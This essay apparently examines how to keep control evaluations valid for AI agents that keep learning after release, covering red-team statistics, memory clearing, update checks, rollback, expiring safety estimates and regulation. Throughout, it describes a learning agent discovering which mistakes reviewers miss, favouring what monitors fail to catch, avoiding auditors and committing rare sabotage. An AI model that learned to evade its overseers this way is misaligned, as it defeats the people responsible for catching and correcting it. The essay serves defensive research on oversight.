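The correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. If attacks succeed in 10% of episodes on average, a correlation of 0.1 means that success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. With 200 episodes per run, the design effect is

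$$1+199 \times 0.1 = 20.9, \qquad \frac{6000}{20.9} \approx 287.$$

The 6,000 episodes carry about as much information as 287 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.8 that treating every episode as independent would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended this kind of correction for tests of language models, and said that some published margins were probably too narrow without it.

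Nobody has measured the correlation within runs for learning attackers, and it could be higher than 0.1. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 among agents' repeated attempts at the same question from a general test of ability. Those figures don't carry over directly to episodes in the same run. But if the correlation within runs were 0.3, the 6,000 episodes would give only as much information as about 99 independent ones.

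Making the runs longer adds little information. If the correlation between episodes in the same run is 0.1, 30 runs of any length would give no more information than 300 independent episodes. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, more groups with fewer observations in each are better. For example, 300 runs of 20 episodes would give as much information as about 2,070 independent episodes. But those runs would show only what an attacker can do in its first 20 tasks. A red team that wants to study learning over 200 tasks needs more runs of that length.

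Scoring the same attacks repeatedly is also a poor substitute. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

If no attack succeeds, researchers can't estimate the correlation, because every episode has the same outcome. Kaur also warns against putting the corrected number of episodes into formulas meant for independent trials. Counting runs instead of episodes is simpler. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a successful attack put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of deployments in which an attack would succeed. If the true share were 5%, no attack would succeed in 30 runs about 21% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 runs, or 60,000 episodes.

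### Beyond the simulated length

For the coding agent, 200 tasks is about six days of work. A company that plans to use the agent for a year would need to simulate 12,000 tasks per run, or 360,000 for 30 runs. The company will be tempted to extrapolate from how attackers' success changes over 200 tasks instead.

Suppose the attackers' success rate rises quickly and then levels off at about 20%. This suggests that they have learned most of what they can quickly learn from this work and these safeguards. If nothing else changes, they will probably succeed about as often on the next 200 tasks as on the last few dozen.

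A slow rise in the attacker's success rate could easily look flat. Suppose the rate increases by two percentage points each time the attacker's experience doubles. Researchers might compare the 20 tasks around the 100th with the last 20. Even with 30 runs, the margin of error on that comparison is about four points, so they would probably miss the increase. Over a year's work, the attacker's experience would double almost six more times after task 200, raising its success rate from 20% to about 32%.

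The attacker might also make a rare discovery. Suppose each task gives it a 0.01% chance of finding a serious weakness. There is about a 55% chance that none of the 30 runs would find it, in which case the curve would stay flat. In a deployment of 12,000 tasks, the agent would have about a 70% chance of finding it.

A learning curve may level off because there is nothing more to learn in the environment. In one task from Asawa and colleagues, an agent has to use a series of 90 scans to work out which radio channels are in use. Five channels dominate the first 30 scans, four more begin to appear in the next 30, and all 13 are active only in the last 30. An agent could stop improving by scan 30 and start again at scan 31. Changes to a company's software, reviewers and rules can also give an attacker something new to learn.

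If runs end when the safeguards catch the attacker, the later part of the curve describes only attackers that haven't been caught, which may be unusually cautious or just lucky. The red team should report how many runs were still going at each point, and use copies to measure the catch rate before any runs end this way.

A company can reduce the need for extrapolation by repeating the exercise during deployment, starting from a copy of the agent's current memory. Two hundred simulated tasks would then cover roughly the next six days of deployment, and the simulated attacker would start with months of real experience. But if the agent has been honest so far, its notes may leave out things an attacker would have recorded, such as which mistakes reviewers failed to notice. So the company would still need some runs in which the attacker builds its own memory from the start.

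## Limiting, checking and undoing what the model learns

A company can also make extrapolation unnecessary by limiting how long the agent learns. If it clears the agent's memory after every 200 tasks, a 200-task exercise covers everything the agent can learn before it has to start again.

Clearing memory is one of six measures that make a learning model more like the fixed model the company tested. Under the fixed-model assumption, the model follows the same rule in every episode, no information passes between episodes, and the model learns nothing about the safeguards. The table shows how far each measure restores these conditions.

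| Measure | What it restores | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory | No information passes from before the reset to after it | Context and external stores; for weights, only by reloading the originals |
| Separating memories | No information passes between users or tasks | External stores, and weights if each user has a separate set |
| Keeping verdicts out of the learning data | The model learns less about the safeguards | Every kind of learning, but never completely |
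| Allowing only readable, filtered notes | Nothing fully, but people can see what passes between episodes | External stores |
| Holding updates until checks pass | The same rule in every episode until the next approved update | External stores and weights |
| Returning to an earlier version | The model as it was when the company saved that version | External stores and weights |

### Clearing and separating memories

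The coding agent sees about four audits in 200 tasks, so it can learn very little about what auditors prefer to check. In a year it would see 240. Clearing its memory limits how much of this evidence it accumulates, but also removes useful lessons, like those that helped the models in the bank experiment.

Researchers can also reset a model's weights between sessions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them to improve at maths. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began from the original weights, so neither improvements nor damage could build up. The researchers still want a person to approve every model that has edited its own weights.

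Clearing the agent's memory fails if the information survives elsewhere, such as in comments the agent left in the company's code. A red-team exercise should therefore start with the material earlier sessions left behind, even if the agent's memory is empty.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend isolating sensitive memories by user, task and level of access. Suppose 20 teams share the coding agent's 1,000 monthly tasks equally, and the agent keeps a separate memory for each team. Each memory then records about one audit a month instead of 20, while the overseers can still combine evidence from all 1,000 tasks.

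The drawback of separate agents is that every team has to teach its agent the same lessons. There are also 20 different agents to test, so 60 planted tests of each would take 1,200 runs. Separation fails if the agents can read each other's work, or if identical copies reach the same conclusion independently.

### Keeping verdicts out of the learning data

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back each weight update until the model produces an output that the monitor approves. The model then never trains on rejected outputs, which the essay predicts will reduce its ability only slightly. However, the model can still learn to favour whatever the monitor misses, as in the earlier example of the two harmful shortcuts.

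A company could prevent this by choosing at random, before any monitoring, which tasks the model may learn from, and keeping to that choice whatever the monitor finds. But then the model would sometimes train on harmful work that the monitor had caught. The company must either accept some bad examples in the training data or let the data reveal which ones get caught. Both problems are small while harmful episodes are rare. If such episodes become common, the company should stop the learning.

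Withholding verdicts also deprives an honest agent of corrections it could learn from. And the company cannot hide everything, because the agent will notice blocked commands and deleted code.

### Readable notes

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a passing remark, once stored, may later look like established knowledge. They recommend that every note record where it came from, apply only to a stated purpose and expire after a set time. Old or doubtful notes shouldn't influence important actions until someone has checked them. For example, a note that changes to tests don't need review might apply to only one project and expire after 30 days.

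Expiry matters because filters make mistakes. If a filter stops 90% of notes about reviewers' habits and the agent writes ten of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. Without an expiry date, that note could influence every later session. Even a filter that caught every note about reviewers' habits wouldn't stop the harm that Liang and colleagues found, which came from ordinary work notes.

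A company can restrict the agent's learning much further. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system with a frozen model and a small trainable part. The trainable part learns only how often to use each written instruction in a fixed list, so it can't store a new fact. Prompts and tools can also change, but each new version must be recorded and pass a statistical test.

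Sengupta's methods raised the number of software problems solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each result comes from a single run, and the methods also gave the model extra attempts and had it write its own tests. The restriction clearly limits improvement, because the tests can only select among things the frozen model can already do.

### Holding updates until checks pass

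If a company approves one update a week, the model's weights stay fixed for a week, which is long enough for people to audit the version in use. But the model learns much more slowly than it would with Cursor's five-hour cycle.

The quality of the check matters as well as its timing. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) had agents repeatedly revise their own prompts, memory and tools. When the researchers accepted every version that scored higher on a test set, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior. A stricter statistical check reduced this to 2.78%, and the agents still improved by an average of 24.84 percentage points.

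Strict checks on updates can hinder learning. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Ma and Wu with a robot-pushing task. A very cautious check accepted no updates, and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the robot learned better when it accepted every update than when it used either check.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a check on simulated robots blocked all 12 updates the researchers had deliberately made worse, but it also rejected 22.5% of the good ones. Twelve bad updates are too few to rule out a miss rate of about 22%.

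Repeated attempts make a harmful version more likely to pass by luck. A version with a 5% chance of passing each time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts. Gao and colleagues add that reusing the same test data makes later versions look better than they are, because the agent used earlier results on that data to build them.

Checks can also miss changes outside the areas they test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that repeating old tests protects only the skills those tests cover. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far an update's effects spread by comparing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers before and after training on medical questions. Training changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of the others. The test had many more non-medical questions, so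 two-thirds of the changed answers were non-medical.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points. The spread fell when Usama and Qadir also trained models to preserve their old answers to a sample of other questions, by a factor of three to seven for most of the updates they tried this on. With one of the two main models, this extra training reduced an already small medical gain.

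*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends trying a new version on a small share of real work before releasing it fully, with stricter checks for agents that have powerful tools. This suits products with millions of users, but for the coding agent, 5% of a day's work is fewer than two tasks.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using a hosted model also test each update against their own requirements before adopting it. They can do this only if the provider keeps the old version available while they test.

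### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback means replacing the current version with a saved one, but the company first has to notice that something is wrong. In the robot experiment, an automatic detector caught 9 of the 12 harmful updates after release. The three it missed were all in one training run.

The company also has to choose which version to restore. The cumulative-sum test described earlier took about 120 tasks on average to detect a harmful habit, or about three and a half days of the coding agent's work. At one update every five hours, about 17 more updates would go live in that time, so the previous version would have the same habit. A log of what the model learned, and when, would help the company find a version from before the change.

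*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends restoring all parts of a version together, since an old model may not work with newer memory or software. Qin and colleagues note that a restored robot skill may also perform worse than it once did if the robot's surroundings have changed.

Rollback discards useful lessons and can't reverse harm that has already happened. The agent's earlier code stays in use until someone removes it, and anyone who obtained a leaked password still has it. If the company then resumes training on the same data with the same reward, the model may well relearn the same habit.

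### An estimate with an expiry date

A company that lets its model keep learning can put an expiry date on its safety estimate. Let $p$ be the failure rate it measured in testing, and suppose that one update can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\delta$. After one update the failure rate is at most $p + \delta$, and after two it is at most $p + 2\delta$. After $T$ updates,

$$p_T \le p + T\delta.$$

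If the company accepts a failure rate of at most $L$, the estimate holds for

$$T \le \frac{L-p}{\delta}$$

updates. With $p = 0.1\%$, $\delta = 0.05\%$ and $L = 0.5\%$, that is eight updates, or 40 hours at one every five hours. Then the company has to test again, and the count restarts from the new result.

By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is at most 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, so testing every 40 hours would require about 12,600 tests a week. For the estimate to stay valid for 30 days, or 144 updates, each update could change the failure rate by no more than about 0.003 percentage points.

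*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to study whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It divides the error that an evaluator can tolerate by the rate at which the model drifts, which gives the time until the error exceeds that tolerance. Wang suggests times ranging from hours for financial trading to months for medical AI. Usama and Qadir prove that the changes from a series of updates can add up in the same way. If each update may change 5% of decisions outside its intended area, their limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, and no longer rules anything out.

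Adding up the changes overestimates the total if updates move the model in random directions, since many will cancel out. Eight random changes of 0.05 points typically add up to about 0.14 points instead of 0.40, and reaching 0.40 would take about 64 updates, or 13 days. But training often pushes the model in a consistent direction, so the shorter expiry date is safer. Composer, for example, made fewer and fewer edits because its reward kept favouring clarifying questions.

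An evaluation can become outdated even if nobody intends the model to learn. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings. The agent's quality changed noticeably even between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its quality was as large as the biggest change they saw around any update. The five-week estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

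Two of the reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches, which is more than the agent improved over the whole study (0.53). A company that replaced one of its auditors could therefore mistake the new auditor's different standards for a change in the agent.

Some limits don't need an expiry date because they hold whatever the model learns. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers an AI system that analyses data by choosing from a fixed set of methods. The system's rate of false findings can't exceed that of a rule that reports a finding whenever any method in the set does. Learning can't raise this limit, because it can't add methods to the set. A company can similarly restrict an agent to a fixed set of actions, but the agent then can't do work that needs any others.

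### Why outside tests can't easily establish δ

Bakman and colleagues proved that no one can determine in advance, from a model's answers alone, how much an update will change the model. Testers can compare the model before and after each update, but then they have to detect a very small change.

Measuring a change of 0.05 percentage points in a 0.1% failure rate is slow, because a margin of error that size requires about 31,000 independent tests of each version. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions takes fewer tests. Usama and Qadir's most efficient test can show with 172 questions that an update changed at most 2% of decisions, provided none of the answers change. For a limit of 0.05%, it would need about 7,000 questions with no changed answers.

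Even an unchanged model would fail that test. Usama and Qadir ran the same questions through each model twice, grouping them differently for processing. Small numerical differences changed 0.71% of one model's multiple-choice answers and 0.95% of another's, which is at least 50 changes over 7,000 questions. In open-ended conversation, the substance of 11% to 21% of the replies changed, and no update passed the test.

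Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler measure that counts how often a new version makes a different kind of decision, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. They acknowledge that it can't detect changes in an answer's content. If the coding agent began to write flawed code where it used to write sound code, the count wouldn't change.

All these measurements are also averages. An average change of 0.05% could mean that the agent behaves completely differently on one task in 2,000 and exactly as before on the rest. For the coding agent, that is one task every two months, which may be enough for sabotage.

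Developers can look inside a model to measure how much an update shifts the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found that unintended changes correlated closely with the size of this shift. Outsiders who see only the final answers can't measure the shift directly.

Developers could also restrict the model's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) and *SafeAdapt* (2026) describe methods for calculating a region of weights in which every version of the model meets a given safety requirement. In *SafeAdapt*, the developer moves the weights back into this region whenever an update takes them outside it. The guarantee holds after any number of updates, but it covers only the original task and requires a precise definition of unsafe behaviour. It is far from clear how to define sabotage that precisely.

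### Whether learning will stay readable and limited

One view is that companies can keep their present methods if the agent stores what it learns only in readable notes of limited size. They can compare the agent with and without its notes, and delete the notes to return to a model they have already tested. Abbas and colleagues recommend putting new information into memory first, and changing the weights only for patterns that have proved stable and only after repeating the old tests.

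Setting limits has some theoretical support. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds that a system that modifies itself can keep the usual statistical guarantees if each new version beats the old one by a set margin on test data and the system stays within a set level of complexity. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that readable methods will be good enough to automate most office jobs.

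The other view is that competition will favour learning that is shared, opaque and unlimited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is immense pressure for models to learn through their weights, because users want a coding assistant that learns their team's conventions and stops repeating its mistakes. Sharing those lessons between copies means each copy doesn't have to relearn them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that somebody will eventually release open models with no limit on their updates. If those models are much more capable, companies may feel they have to do the same.

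The essay also cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing entire new fields of knowledge would require changing a model's weights, because notes couldn't hold so many unfamiliar and connected ideas. He doubts that language models could invent such fields at all.

The outcome probably depends on how much more a model can learn through its weights than through notes. The evidence so far doesn't show that learning through weights has a large commercial advantage. Most products use external stores, and Cursor's weight updates brought modest gains. But Cursor's figures only compare versions of one product, so they are weak evidence of what years of learning could achieve.

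According to the essay, companies may keep their least readable models for internal use and release frozen versions to the public. That would protect ordinary users, but the models that are hardest to check would be working inside AI companies, where sabotage could affect the next generation of models. Readable notes seem better for control, though more because people can delete them than because reading them shows what the agent will do.

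### Rules on changes after release

Some regulators already allow developers to declare changes in advance. Usama and Qadir cite two examples from 2024. The EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes a system makes through learning, if the original assessment covered them. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan for future modifications.

These rules work well only if updates stay within the declared area, and Usama and Qadir found that ordinary training often doesn't keep them there. In their tests of specialised updates, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in the area the update was meant to affect. They propose that developers publish a digital fingerprint of the declared area before training, so that nobody can change it afterwards to fit the results. A further problem in control is that no developer would declare that an update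 will make its agent better at avoiding auditors.

Other laws depend on how a model was built. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Training computation is a poor guide to the abilities of a model that keeps learning from its users. Continued learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for what the model does. If an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches a model to discriminate, the agent caused the change, but the developer is better able to detect it. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously, which could threaten users' privacy.

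Anthropic's exemption for patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation also assumes that a model comes in separate versions. If a model were updated every five hours and each update used 0.1% of that computation, 50 updates would reach 5% in about ten days. The rule would need a running total to cover a model that learns continuously.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring models to stay within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if they go beyond it. An expiry date could also trigger a new evaluation. The rule would also have to specify what the company does until the new results are ready, such as pausing all updates or going back to the tested version.
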